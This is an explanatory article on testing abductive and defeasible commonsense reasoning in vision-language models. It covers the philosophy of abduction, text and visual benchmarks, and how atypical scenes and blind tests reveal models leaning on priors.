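# Abductive and Defeasible Commonsense Reasoning in Vision-Language Models, and What Atypical Scenes Reveal

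## What abductive and defeasible reasoning are, and how they became tests for models

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Many questions about a picture have answers that the picture doesn't show, such as why the kitchen floor is wet or what the crowd is running from. To answer them, a model has to infer the most plausible explanation of incomplete observations, which philosophers call abductive reasoning. The model also has to weaken or withdraw its explanation when later evidence counts against it. Reasoning that allows for this is called defeasible. Researchers first built tests of both abilities for text-only models and later adapted them to images and video.

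*Black Swan* (2024), a set of test questions about unexpected events in video, gives an everyday example of both kinds of reasoning. An onlooker arrives after a crash, sees two damaged cars in the middle of a junction, and concludes by abduction that one of the drivers ran a red light. Then a police officer mentions that the traffic lights had failed, and the onlooker blames the lights instead, which shows that the first conclusion was defeasible.

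### Abduction, defeasibility and deduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term "abduction" and gave it a three-line schema: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be "a matter of course"; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. If C is the crash and A is the red light, the conclusion is the onlooker's guess, which the schema supports but falls far short of proving.

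Peirce used "abduction" in a narrower sense than most people do now. Igor Douven's *Peirce on Abduction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Peirce was describing how people form hypotheses, and that his writings on abduction never mention a best explanation. Douven's *Abduction* (2011), in the same encyclopedia, sets out the modern sense, inference to the best explanation, in which a reasoner compares several candidate explanations and infers the one that best explains the evidence. The usual criteria for "best" are simplicity, generality and coherence with well-established theories. Douven concedes that nobody understands these criteria particularly well.

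Deduction works differently. In a valid deductive argument the premises guarantee the conclusion, so no added premise can ever remove it. Logicians call this property monotony and write it as follows, where Σ is a set of premises, φ a conclusion and Σ′ any further premises:

If Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ.

If every car in the junction has passed the camera, and the grey car is in the junction, then the grey car has passed the camera, and news about the traffic lights doesn't change that. The inference to the red light, however, violates monotony. It is reasonable given only the two damaged cars, but not once the officer's report is added, even though the cars are still just as damaged.

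Early AI researchers needed a logic for such cases because programs rarely have complete information. Raymond Reiter proposed one in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), and the 1980 journal version made default logic widely known. A default rule has a condition, a conclusion, and an assumption that must be consistent with everything known. For the junction, the condition might be that two cars have collided at traffic lights, the assumption that the lights work, and the conclusion that a driver ran a red light. The officer's report contradicts the assumption, so the rule no longer applies. Reiter described default conclusions as beliefs that may be modified or rejected after later observations.

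However, the report does not prove that both drivers behaved well. The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of evidence an undercutting defeater, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the original evidence supports the conclusion in a particular case, as the failed lights do here. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion. Footage in which both drivers enter on green, and one turns across the other's path, would rebut the onlooker's guess.

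Writers disagree about whether abduction is a form of defeasible reasoning. The entry on defeasible reasoning excludes it and limits the term to rules of thumb that allow exceptions, though it describes the exclusion as somewhat artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) includes it, with the example of someone who infers rain from wet streets and then remembers that the street cleaners came today. The wider usage suits the tests better. An abductive test requires an explanation, while a defeasible test supplies a conclusion and requires a judgment about how new evidence affects it.

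### How a vision-language model answers, and where its prior comes from

Most vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a connecting layer converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. With video, the system does the same for a sample of frames. The language model takes the picture and the question as one sequence, computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train these networks on enormous amounts of text and on images with captions or questions. Whatever appears often in that material tends to become probable in the output. If most written accounts of crashes blame a driver, "ran a red light" is a likely answer to a question about a crash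 even before the model receives a picture. An expectation that a model or a person has before seeing the image is called a prior. On ordinary scenes, the prior and the picture usually support the same answer, which can mislead evaluators about how the model reached it.

### The two text tasks behind the visual tests

Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, turned abduction into a test for language models. Each item gives an earlier observation, O₁, and a later one, O₂, and the model must explain what happened in between. For example, Jenny leaves a window slightly open when she goes to work, and she comes home to a mess. In one task the model chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in the other it writes its own. The researchers took the observations from the beginnings and endings of five-sentence stories and paid crowd workers to write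 plausible explanations linking them. In a separate task, workers made each explanation implausible by changing no more than five words. The dataset has about 20,000 pairs of observations and over 200,000 explanations.

The task has a probabilistic form. The best hypothesis h is the one with the highest probability given both observations, and by Bayes' rule

P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁).

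The last factor is the prior, which is how probable h is before the outcome is known. The factor before it measures how well h accounts for the outcome. Suppose drivers at the junction run red lights ten times as often as the signals fail, and each is equally likely to cause a crash. After a crash, leaving other causes aside, the probability that a driver running a red light caused it is about 91%. Once the officer reports that the signals failed, that failure is enough to explain the crash, and the probability that a driver also ran a red light falls back to roughly what it was before the crash.

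A model can go wrong by weighing the observations separately. Bhagavatula and colleagues give the example of Carl, who goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. His frustration alone suggests a rude cashier, but considered together with his errand, it suggests that the store had corn tortillas and no flour ones.

Their best model, a version of the language model BERT that they had trained on the task, chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people and 50% for guessing. The score was low partly by design, because the researchers had used BERT itself to filter out pairs that were easy to tell apart. Before the filtering, it scored 88%. They also tested versions of BERT with some of the evidence withheld. Given only the two hypotheses, BERT still scored 59.5%, and given the hypotheses and the second observation, it scored 66.6%. Most of its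 margin over guessing therefore didn't require comparing the two observations. Researchers who work with vision-language models run the same kind of check by removing the image.

Scores on the choosing task have risen a good deal since. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) measured 87.2% for both OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, and the much older GPT-4o. They used reduced test sets for some experiments and advise caution in comparing their figures with those of other studies. Scores may have little room left to rise, since people disagree with about one in eleven of the test's answers.

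The second text task is about revision. Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, gave it a form with three parts: a premise P, which is what is first known; a hypothesis H, the conclusion under judgment; and an update U, the evidence that arrives afterwards. The definitions rest on human judgment:

- U is a weakener if a person who knows P would most likely find H less likely to be true after learning U.
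- U is a strengthener if that person would most likely find H more likely to be true after learning U.

Let Pr be the probability that such a person would assign. A weakener then satisfies Pr(H | P, U) < Pr(H | P), and a strengthener reverses the inequality. The update may not contradict the premise, so "there was no crash" doesn't count as a weakener in the example of the two cars. "The traffic lights had failed" does, and "one driver was late for a flight" is a mild strengthener. In another example, from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), people are sitting around a rectangular table, so they are probably having a work meeting. The update that they are toddlers weakens that hypothesis.

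In the standard version of the task, the model reads P, H and U and labels the update as a strengthener or a weakener. The label gives only the direction of the change, so a model may label every update correctly and still badly misjudge how much each one changes the probability of the hypothesis. A hypothesis can still be more likely than not after a weakener, or improbable after a strengthener. A single update also cannot show whether a model would restore a conclusion it had dropped. *DERELAB* (2026), a newer text benchmark, tests this by releasing facts one at a time, so that a conclusion may fall and later return. At the junction, a repair log might show that the lights failed only after the crash, which would make the reckless driver the likely cause again. Some of the added facts are irrelevant and should not change the conclusion.

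Moving from text to pictures required little new theory. *Can Video Large Multimodal Models Think Like Doubters-or Double-Down* (2025) keeps the definitions of weakener and strengthener but replaces the written premise with a video clip. The model can either label a given update as a weakener or strengthener, or write an update of the requested type.

### Producing an explanation and choosing one

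The difference between Peirce's sense of abduction and the modern one determines what a test measures. Salimi and colleagues split abduction into generating hypotheses and selecting among them, and they classify published tests accordingly. A multiple-choice test covers only selection. Its author has already listed the broken lights as an option, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model would have thought of them.

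Philosophers have objected that neither Peirce's schema nor inference to the best explanation supplies the hypotheses it relies on. Harry Frankfurt argued that Peirce's schema cannot produce a new idea, since the hypothesis A already appears in its second line. Bas van Fraassen argued that the best available explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot". The writer of a multiple-choice question avoids van Fraassen's problem by including an acceptable explanation among the options, but nobody does this for the model outside the test.

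Models' ability to choose an explanation and their ability to write one may improve at different rates. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 tie on Bhagavatula's choosing task, but in the same survey they differ widely when writing explanations for unlikely outcomes. For the writing task, Salimi and colleagues compared each model's explanations with improved versions of crowd workers' explanations. GPT-4o's won 33% of the comparisons and GPT-5.4's won 61.5%.

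### Question formats, chance levels and scoring

Visual tests of abduction and revision use three formats: multiple choice, yes/no and free text. In multiple choice, random guessing scores one divided by the number of options, which is 50% with two options and about 33% with three, as in *Black Swan*. A score of 65% is therefore 30% of the way from guessing to a perfect score with two options, but about 48% of the way with three. The content of the wrong options, or distractors, matters as much as their number, because a model can reach the right answer by discarding options that are absurd or oddly worded. In Bhagavatula and colleagues' multiple-choice task, BERT's accuracy was lowest, at 62.5%, when the wrong explanation also made a coherent story but was less plausible than the right one.

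In a yes/no question, the model must judge a single hypothesis against the evidence, with no rival hypothesis for comparison. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, but the more useful baseline is the frequency of the more common answer. If "yes" is correct for 60% of the questions, a model that always answers "yes" scores 60% without using any evidence.

Free text is the only one of these formats in which the model has to write the explanation itself. Random words almost never make an explanation, so the chance level is close to zero, but the answers are harder to score. The cheapest method compares the answer with a human-written reference explanation. BLEU, an old and common measure, counts the runs of words that the two texts share. On the writing task of Bhagavatula and colleagues, explanations by people scored only 8.25 out of 100 on BLEU, although human judges accepted 96% of them. The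 best model of 2019 scored about 3, and the judges accepted 45% of its explanations. BLEU correctly ranked people above the model, but its scores didn't show how good either was. Newer measures compare meanings instead of words, but they also penalize good explanations that differ from the reference.

That penalty can be severe. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, studied puzzles in which a model has to find the rule behind a few examples, and found that scoring against a single reference answer marked about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. They propose scoring hypotheses without a reference, by whether they fit the observations, how many new cases they make predictions about, and how much they differ from one another. This works because the rules can be run as computer programs. An explanation like "the lights had failed" can't be run, so for everyday scenes researchers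 mostly rely on people, who are slow and expensive, or on another language model that grades each answer, for instance from 1 to 5 for its similarity to a reference. But a grading model also has a prior, which may lead it to give a correct but unusual explanation a low mark, just as the tested model's prior may keep it from producing one.

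## Why success on typical scenes does not show how a model reached its answer

In a still from a film, a server brings a plate of pancakes to a table of diners. If a vision-language model predicts that the server will hand the pancakes to one of them, it may have used the plate, the table and the people's gestures. Or it may have relied on what usually happens in a restaurant, which it could have done without the picture. The answer is the same either way, so a test that scores only answers cannot show how the model reached it.

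The same problem arises with every typical scene, meaning one whose correct answer agrees with the common prior. In an atypical scene, the correct answer conflicts with the prior, as it would if the server sat down and ate the pancakes. *Black Swan* argues for using unexpected videos because high scores on typical scenes may come from either good perception and reasoning or statistical recall.

### How benchmarks fill with typical scenes

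Researchers who need thousands of pictures usually take them from existing collections, where ordinary events dominate. VQA, one of the most widely used sets of questions about photographs, uses pictures that people had posted to Flickr. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, note that many of them show people surfing or playing Wii. Rare things are hard to find in such a collection, even for someone looking for them. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, showed crowd workers questions from VQA, each with 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one that would change the answer. For 22% of the questions, the workers found none. Sometimes the object in question was missing from all 24 photographs, and sometimes the picture they needed was rare, such as one of a banana that isn't yellow.

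The way people write questions also adds bias. The workers who wrote the VQA questions could see the photograph, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one. As a result, "yes" is the right answer to 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a", without reading the rest, is correct 87% of the time. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that begin "What sport is".

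Benchmarks that ask for inferences have similar sources. The pancake example comes from VCR, a set of 290,000 multiple-choice questions about 110,000 film scenes, which *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced. A trained filter discarded dull images, such as a close-up of a syringe, but an interesting image can still be typical. *VisualCOMET* (2020) asks what happened before a still image, what will happen next and what the people intend. One of its images shows a desperate man clinging to a statue in the water, and the suggested explanation is that his ship had started to sink. The scene is dramatic, but most people would expect that explanation.

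*ActivityNet-QA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) contains 58,000 question-answer pairs about 5,800 web videos. NExT-QA has 5,440 videos of daily life, including outdoor activities and social scenes (*Rethinking Multi-Modal Alignment in Video Question Answering from Feature and Sample Perspectives*, 2022). Just over half of its test questions ask why or how something happened (*Addressing Blind Guessing*, 2024). A test of abduction needs such questions about causes, but in everyday footage the cause is usually the expected one.

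VCR shows how much such expectations can help a model answer without the image. Each correct answer in VCR also appears as a wrong answer to three other questions, so the options alone reveal almost nothing about which one is correct. The language model BERT scored 27.7% when given only the options, against 25% for guessing. It scored 53.9% when given the question as well, still without the image. Some of that gain may come from matching topics, since an answer borrowed from another question often fits less well than the original. The best model that used the images scored 65.1%, about 11 points more than BERT without them, and people scored 91.0%.

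### How a prior can beat a reader

Suppose a benchmark has 95 typical items and 5 atypical ones. One model ignores the image and always gives the answer that is most likely under the prior. It gets every typical item right and every atypical item wrong, so it scores 95%. A second model uses the image and scores 90% on both kinds of item. The model that ignores the image therefore ranks higher overall, although it scores 0% on the atypical items and the other model scores 90%.

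If a share *t* of the items is typical and the second model reads images with reliability *r*, the first model scores higher whenever *t* is greater than *r*. Improving the second model's reliability from 90% to 94% would not change the ranking.

Real models probably fall in between. Suppose a model answers a share *q* of items from the image, with 90% reliability, and the rest from the prior. Its accuracy is then 1 − 0.1*q* on typical items and 0.9*q* on atypical ones.

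| Items answered from the image | Accuracy on typical items | Accuracy on atypical items | Accuracy on all 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Half | 95% | 45% | 92.5% |
| All | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The overall score falls only slightly as the model answers more items from the image. The difference between accuracy on typical and atypical items is much more informative, because it equals 1 − *q*, the share of items that the model answered from the prior. This assumes that the prior is always right on typical items and always wrong on atypical ones, and that atypical images are no harder to read. If they are harder, the difference overstates the model's reliance on its prior.

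In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) found a milder version of this pattern in real data. They grouped questions by subject, such as the colour of roses, and scored the rare answers in each group separately from the frequent ones. They trained one version of a network on questions with a smoothed distribution of answers and another on the raw, lopsided set. The two versions had close overall scores, 60.7% and 59.8%, but scored 24.6% and 18.3% on the rarest answers. A network that read only the question got 34.8% of the frequent answers right and 24.0% of the rare ones, a proportionally much wider gap than for any network with access to the images.

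Testing models only on atypical items can also reward a model that doesn't use the image. Teney and colleagues showed this with VQA-CP, a rearrangement of VQA in which the answers that are common in training are rare in the test, and vice versa. They wrote a program that ignores the image, recognises the type of question from its first few words, and picks an answer at random, favouring whatever was rare in training. It scored 83% on the test's yes/no questions, more than any published method at the time, but 55% on ordinary yes/no questions held out from the training data. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data. A model that has learned to expect unusual answers will do badly on the typical data.

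### Balanced pairs and blind tests

Researchers have tried to rule out answers that come from the prior by pairing each question with two images that require different answers, or by running a blind test, in which the model gets the same question with the image removed or replaced by noise.

Pairing began with *Yin and Yang* (2015), which collected two nearly identical clip-art scenes for each yes/no question, one where the answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". A model that reads only the question has to give the same answer to both, and language priors did no better than chance. Goyal and colleagues extended the method to photographs and to every type of question by having workers search through similar pictures for one that changed the answer. A network that read only the question scored 48.2% on the original VQA and 41.4% on the balanced version. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge,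 which also received the images, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. This drop was about as large as the question-only network's, which suggests that the winner had relied on the same regularities.

Balancing a question requires a second photograph with a different answer. The workers found none for 22% of the questions, which stayed in the dataset with a single image. These include questions with very strong priors, like the colour of a banana. Goyal and colleagues therefore made it much harder to guess "tennis" when asked about a sport, but did little to prevent a model from guessing "yellow" when asked about a banana.

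Blind tests need no new pictures, so anyone can run them on an existing benchmark. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images or videos from six widely used benchmarks, three general and three medical, and gave the questions to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On average the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. They often described the missing picture in detail and reasoned from the description. The researchers call these descriptions mirages and found no noticeable difference between them and descriptions of real images. A fluent description of a picture in a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer, therefore doesn't prove that the model used a picture.

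The 70–80% figure does not account for guessing. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them. Without the images, it kept 71% of its accuracy but only 57% of its margin over the 20% expected from guessing. The correction would be larger on yes/no questions.

A model's score without the image also depends on its instructions. Many earlier audits told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this approach with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess on all three benchmarks where they made the comparison. Audits that ask for a guess may therefore miss some of the questions that a model can answer without the image.

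Asadi and colleagues also propose a filter, B-Clean, which deletes every question that at least one of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. It removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. Luck accounts for part of this, because if three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right on 49% of them, and the filter would delete those. On the part of MicroVQA that survived, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. The filter keeps only questions that all three models answered wrongly without the images, so the remaining set has a larger share of questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which makes it close to an atypical benchmark.

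A blind test shows that a question can be answered without the picture, but not that a model ignored the picture when it had one. A person who knows that bananas are yellow may still look at the banana. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they do not claim that models never use images. To find out what a model does when it has both a picture and a prior, researchers need scenes in which the two conflict.

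### ContraSense: the same test with and without surprises

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, built two such sets side by side and made the atypical one public under the name ContraSense. Its pictures are constructed images, as in the earlier collections ROME and WHOOPS!. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write captions for impossible or improbable scenes, with six multiple-choice questions each, and an image generator drew the scenes. The captions break expectations in five ways:

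- an object in the wrong setting, such as a wooden boat in a bathroom;
- a wrong attribute, such as a black banana;
- a wrong size, such as a cat that towers over a city;
- a breach of physics, such as a glass of water floating in mid-air;
- a wrong state or function, such as a burning ice cube.

Five people then checked the results. They threw out pictures that didn't match their captions, and they rewrote or removed questions that revealed their own answers, such as "What color is the green tiger in the image?" Of the 18,000 candidate images with captions, 783 remained, with six questions each, for a total of 4,698 questions. The questions cover the type, colour and number of the objects, how they relate to each other, whether an object is counterintuitive, and which of five descriptions captures the oddity. For the typical set, the researchers used the same template but asked for scenes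 that agree with common sense, and they replaced the questions about oddities with questions about function.

The headline score, Contra-Acc, counts an image as correct only if the model answers all six questions correctly.

| Model | Typical set | Counterintuitive set | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 79.18% | 36.91% | 42.27 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat | 80.97% | 35.89% | 45.08 |
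| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 81.74% | 37.55% | 44.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 91.95% | 54.02% | 37.93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.44% | 51.98% | 33.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.72% | 47.13% | 33.59 |
| GPT-4o | 85.44% | 52.11% | 33.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.08% | 60.03% | 26.05 |

People scored 96.04% on the counterintuitive set. Every model scored far lower on that set than on the typical one, and a model's score on typical scenes was a poor predictor of its score on counterintuitive ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored about six points higher than GPT-4.1 on typical scenes but six points lower on counterintuitive ones. DeepSeek-VL and Gemini 2.0 Flash were almost level on typical scenes but 11 points apart on counterintuitive ones. Among the counterintuitive scenes, most models scored lowest on those with wrong states or functions. GPT-4.1 scored 45% on these, compared with 62% on scenes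 with objects in the wrong setting.

Much of the size of these differences comes from the scoring rule. Suppose a model answers 97% of single questions correctly on typical scenes and 92% on counterintuitive ones, and that its errors are independent. Its chance of getting all six right is 0.97⁶, or about 83%, on typical scenes and 0.92⁶, or about 61%, on counterintuitive ones, so a five-point difference becomes a 22-point one. Under the same assumption, GPT-4.1's scores of 86% and 60% correspond to an accuracy per question of about 97.5% on typical scenes and 91.8% on counterintuitive ones. This is a much smaller drop, although the rate of wrong answers still more than triples. If the errors cluster on the same images, which is likely, the true accuracy per question on the counterintuitive set is lower than 91.8%.

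The average over all the questions also includes many that don't test the model's expectations, because many questions about a counterintuitive picture have ordinary answers. If a picture shows a black banana next to two apples, a question about the number of apples doesn't test the model's prior about bananas. Lin and colleagues therefore hand-picked a subset in which the question itself goes against expectation, and scored each answer separately. GPT-4.1 got 45% of these right and the other models between about 32% and 43%, while guessing would score 20%. This is stronger evidence than the headline score that expectations matter, but the researchers chose the questions themselves and report neither a typical counterpart nor a human score for the subset.

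Lin and colleagues also ran a blind test with noise in place of the images. The models averaged over 95% on the typical set and did much worse on the counterintuitive set. The high score on the typical set directly supports the argument about typical scenes, because the models hardly needed the picture to answer. The comparison between the two sets is weaker evidence, because the questions were different. In the typical set the models answered a commonsense question, while in the counterintuitive set they had to choose the description of the oddity. Nobody can identify the oddity in a picture they haven't seen, so a low blind score was to be expected. A cleaner test would ask the same question, such as the colour of a banana, in both sets with the images replaced by noise.

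The models are also old. OpenAI and Google have since replaced all four proprietary ones, and the open ones are small. The scores don't show how much worse current models do on counterintuitive scenes, or whether they still do worse. Relying on typical scenes would be a mistake either way, because showing that a model has no weakness on atypical scenes requires testing it on them.

### When the likely answer is the right one

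Critics of atypical tests can reply that abduction is supposed to favour the most likely explanation, as *Black Swan* itself grants. In its example, a door has been left open and a broken vase is on the floor. A cat or a black swan may have come in and knocked the vase over, and a sensible person would infer that it was the cat. If a test then reveals that it was the swan, that person reasoned well despite giving the wrong answer.

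Bayes' rule shows when this defence holds. Let A be the atypical explanation, T the typical one and E the evidence. Then

P(A | E) / P(T | E) = [P(A) / P(T)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | T)].

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds. The second, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better the atypical explanation accounts for the evidence. Suppose birds break one vase for every 99 that cats break, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. Someone then finds a feather by the vase, which is 20 times more likely if a bird broke it. The odds rise to 20 to 99, which gives the bird a probability of about 17%. The cat is still the better answer, even though the feather is evidence against it. Now suppose the evidence is instead a blurred security video of something with wings, and that such footage is 1,000 times more likely if a bird broke the vase. The odds become 1,000 to 99 and the bird's probability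 is 91%, so it would be a mistake to keep blaming the cat.

With these prior odds, the answer should change only if the evidence is more than 99 times as likely under the atypical explanation as under the ordinary one. An atypical item is a fair test only if it provides evidence at least that strong. A clear photograph of a black banana easily does when the question is about colour. A video with the decisive moment cut out may not, because the remaining footage could fit the ordinary explanation just as well.

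A human baseline on the same items resolves part of the objection. If the atypical answer is correct and people nearly always give it, the evidence in the pictures was strong enough to overcome their expectations. The human score of 96% on ContraSense supports this for simple questions about what is in a picture. It also shows that the generated images were clear enough for people to read, which rules out bad drawing as the main cause of the models' errors.

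But people may bring different priors to the test than models do. Someone who has just seen a burning ice cube and a floating piano will soon expect the next picture to be odd too, and may put the odds of an atypical answer closer to even than to 1 in 99. A model that receives each question in a fresh conversation has not seen the earlier pictures. Mixing typical and atypical items in random order would reduce people's advantage, and telling both people and models how common the odd items are would reduce it further.

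The likelihood ratio also depends on how accurate the model's perception is. Suppose an image encoder registers black for 95 out of 100 black bananas, but also for one in 100 yellow ones, because of shadows and poor light. The signal "black" then has a likelihood ratio of 95. If the prior odds of a black banana are 1 to 99, a model that weighed the evidence perfectly would still answer "yellow". Its error would come from weak perception but would look the same as overreliance on a prior. Kervadec and colleagues found signs that perception matters in this way. When they gave one network a correct list of the objects in each scene instead of the image, its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. The accuracy of networks that worked from images fell steeply as answers became rarer. These networks' lower scores on rare answers therefore don't prove that they perceived the scenes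 correctly and then let a prior override the evidence.

### Failures that need no surprise

Researchers can stop a prior from supplying the answer by using atypical scenes or by asking questions that the prior doesn't help answer. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) takes the second approach with VisReason, a set of 1,505 questions in ten categories. Averaged over the categories, people scored 71.4%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 47.5%. GPT-5.2 scored 35.5% and GPT-4o scored 15.6%.

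The benchmark's stated subject is everyday visual reasoning, but many of its questions are puzzles. They include sudoku, chess and Go positions, spot-the-difference pictures, diagrams from Chinese civil service exams, and photographs whose location the model has to work out. People have no common expectation about which digit belongs in an empty sudoku square. A puzzle like this is neither typical nor atypical, and a wrong answer can't come from a prior about how the world usually looks.

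A check with captions supports the claim that VisReason's questions depend on the image. One model described each image, and another, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered from the description alone. On three well-known benchmarks of exam and mathematics questions with figures, scores fell by less than 6.35%. On VisReason the score fell by 48.12%, which must be a relative drop, not percentage points, since the reasoning version of the same model scores only 22.1% with the images. Unlike a blind test, this check gives the model some information from the picture, and a good caption could report a black banana as easily as a yellow one. The check therefore measures how much of the information needed to answer a question can be put into a short text.

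The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and people varies widely between categories. The model nearly matched people at working out where a photograph was taken, with 76.0% against 80.0%, but scored 4.8% on the spot-the-difference puzzles, where people scored 77.4%. Those puzzles require the model to give the coordinates of a box around each difference, and a box counts only if it overlaps closely enough with the correct one, so a model may notice a difference and still lose the point. Without these puzzles and the one other category that uses boxes, Gemini 3 Pro's average rises to 53.3% and the human average falls to 69.3%, which narrows the gap from 24 points to 16.

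The set-up probably widens the remaining gap, because the human score comes from ten graduate students who each answered the kinds of question they were good at, and the researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning effort to save money. Raising reasoning effort from low to high lifted GPT-5-mini's score from 28.1% to 33.2%. Both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 have since had successors. Even so, a gap of about 16 points on questions where no prior could mislead the models suggests that some of their errors on atypical scenes may be unrelated to the scenes being atypical. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* traces about 90% of the mistakes of one large open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to perception or reasoning, including miscounted objects, misread layouts and wrongly chosen rules.

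## Tests of inferring the best explanation from an image or clip

Most tests of visual abduction use ordinary scenes. In some, the model ranks or chooses among explanations that people have prepared, and in others it writes its own. Models look much closer to human performance when they choose than when they write, but part of that difference comes from how researchers score written answers.

### Ranking explanations of a detail

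A "20 mph" sign beside a road suggests a residential street, even if the picture shows no houses. Hessel, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes*, collected 363,000 inferences of this kind about 103,000 images and named the dataset Sherlock. About four in five of the images are photographs from Flickr, and the rest are film stills from VCR. Crowd workers marked a region of a picture, described what it showed (the clue) and wrote down what the clue suggested (the inference). One worker, for example, inferred from people wearing nametags that they didn't know each other. The workers rated 31% of their inferences as definite, 51% as likely and 18% as possible.

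Models don't write anything in this test. A model receives an image, a marked region and a candidate inference, and returns a number for how plausible the inference is. Hessel and colleagues use these numbers in three tasks:

- retrieval, in which the model ranks about 1,000 inferences, only one of which a worker wrote for the marked region;
- localisation, in which it matches the inferences about an image to the regions that prompted them;
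- comparison, in which it ranks ten plausible inferences about one region, ideally in the order that people would.

They left out writing because a model could answer "this is a photo" every time, which is always true and explains nothing.

Their best model was CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits an image, after further training on the clues and inferences. In retrieval, it ranked the worker's inference first 33.4% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. In localisation, it got 87.2% of the matches right, while a person scored 92.3% on a sample of 101 images and guessing gave 30%. Localisation is partly solvable without the picture, since a version of CLIP that received only the position and size of each region scored 57.3%.

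The comparison task comes closest to inferring the best explanation. In one item, a group of men are marching and carrying bags. People are likely to accept that they are soldiers and unlikely to accept that they are porters, although the bags would fit both. Two people rated each candidate from 1 to 3. For every pair of candidates that a rater scored differently, the model earns a point if it puts them in the same order. Hessel and colleagues then rescale the result so that guessing scores 0:

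score = 2 × (percentage of pairs in the right order − 50).

The best 2022 model scored 27.1 and people scored 42.3. *RCA* (Zhang and Ee, 2023) later reached 31.74 by training small modules added to a CLIP model whose original weights stayed fixed. These scores correspond to ordering 63.6% of the pairs correctly for the 2022 model, 65.9% for RCA and 71.2% for people. RCA trails people by only about five pairs in a hundred, mainly because people often disagree about which of two plausible inferences is better.

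The way Hessel and colleagues chose the ten candidates probably also lowered the models' scores. They used a smaller CLIP model to find inferences that it wrongly ranked above the worker's own, so the task consists largely of CLIP's mistakes. UNITER, which has a different design, was far behind the smallest CLIP model in retrieval but slightly ahead of it in comparison.

### Choosing between pictures

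*NL-Eye* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2024) replaced the written explanations with images. The model receives a premise image and two hypothesis images, and has to choose which hypothesis is more likely to be the cause or outcome of the premise, or to be true at the same time. In one item, the premise shows a man with a broken leg, and the hypotheses show a wet floor with and without a warning sign. The floor without the sign is the better explanation. Twenty annotators proposed the scenes for the 350 items, and two designers produced the pictures with image generators.

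The order of the two hypotheses affected the answers of every model that Ventura and colleagues tested, so they presented each item in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model chose correctly both times. People scored 85%. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 60% when it received the three pictures joined into one. When it received them separately, it scored only 16% because it almost always chose the first hypothesis. It was right on 97% of the items when the first hypothesis was correct, but on only 16% when the second was.

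None of the other models scored above 51%, which is about what a rule based only on the brightness of the top-left pixel gets. This comparison makes the models look worse than they were, because an item counts only if it is answered correctly in both orders. The pixel rule isn't affected by order, so it gets half the items right, while random guessing gets only a quarter. With the pictures joined, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 43%, but it was right 82% of the time in one order and 46% in the other, an average of 64%. Its choices did depend on the pictures, but often not strongly enough to overcome its bias toward one position.

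The models did much better when they were given the written descriptions used to produce the images instead of the images themselves. GPT-4o scored 80% and Claude 3 Opus 81%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies mainly in interpreting images, since the same models could reason about the scenes in words. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the point of each scene, so a description may mention the missing sign and leave out the colour of the walls. When the models described the images themselves and GPT-4o chose on the basis of those descriptions, the scores were between 29% and 40%. The models may have misread the images, or read them well enough but failed to pick out the detail that mattered. The second would be closer to a failure of abduction, because finding an explanation depends on noticing which facts are relevant.

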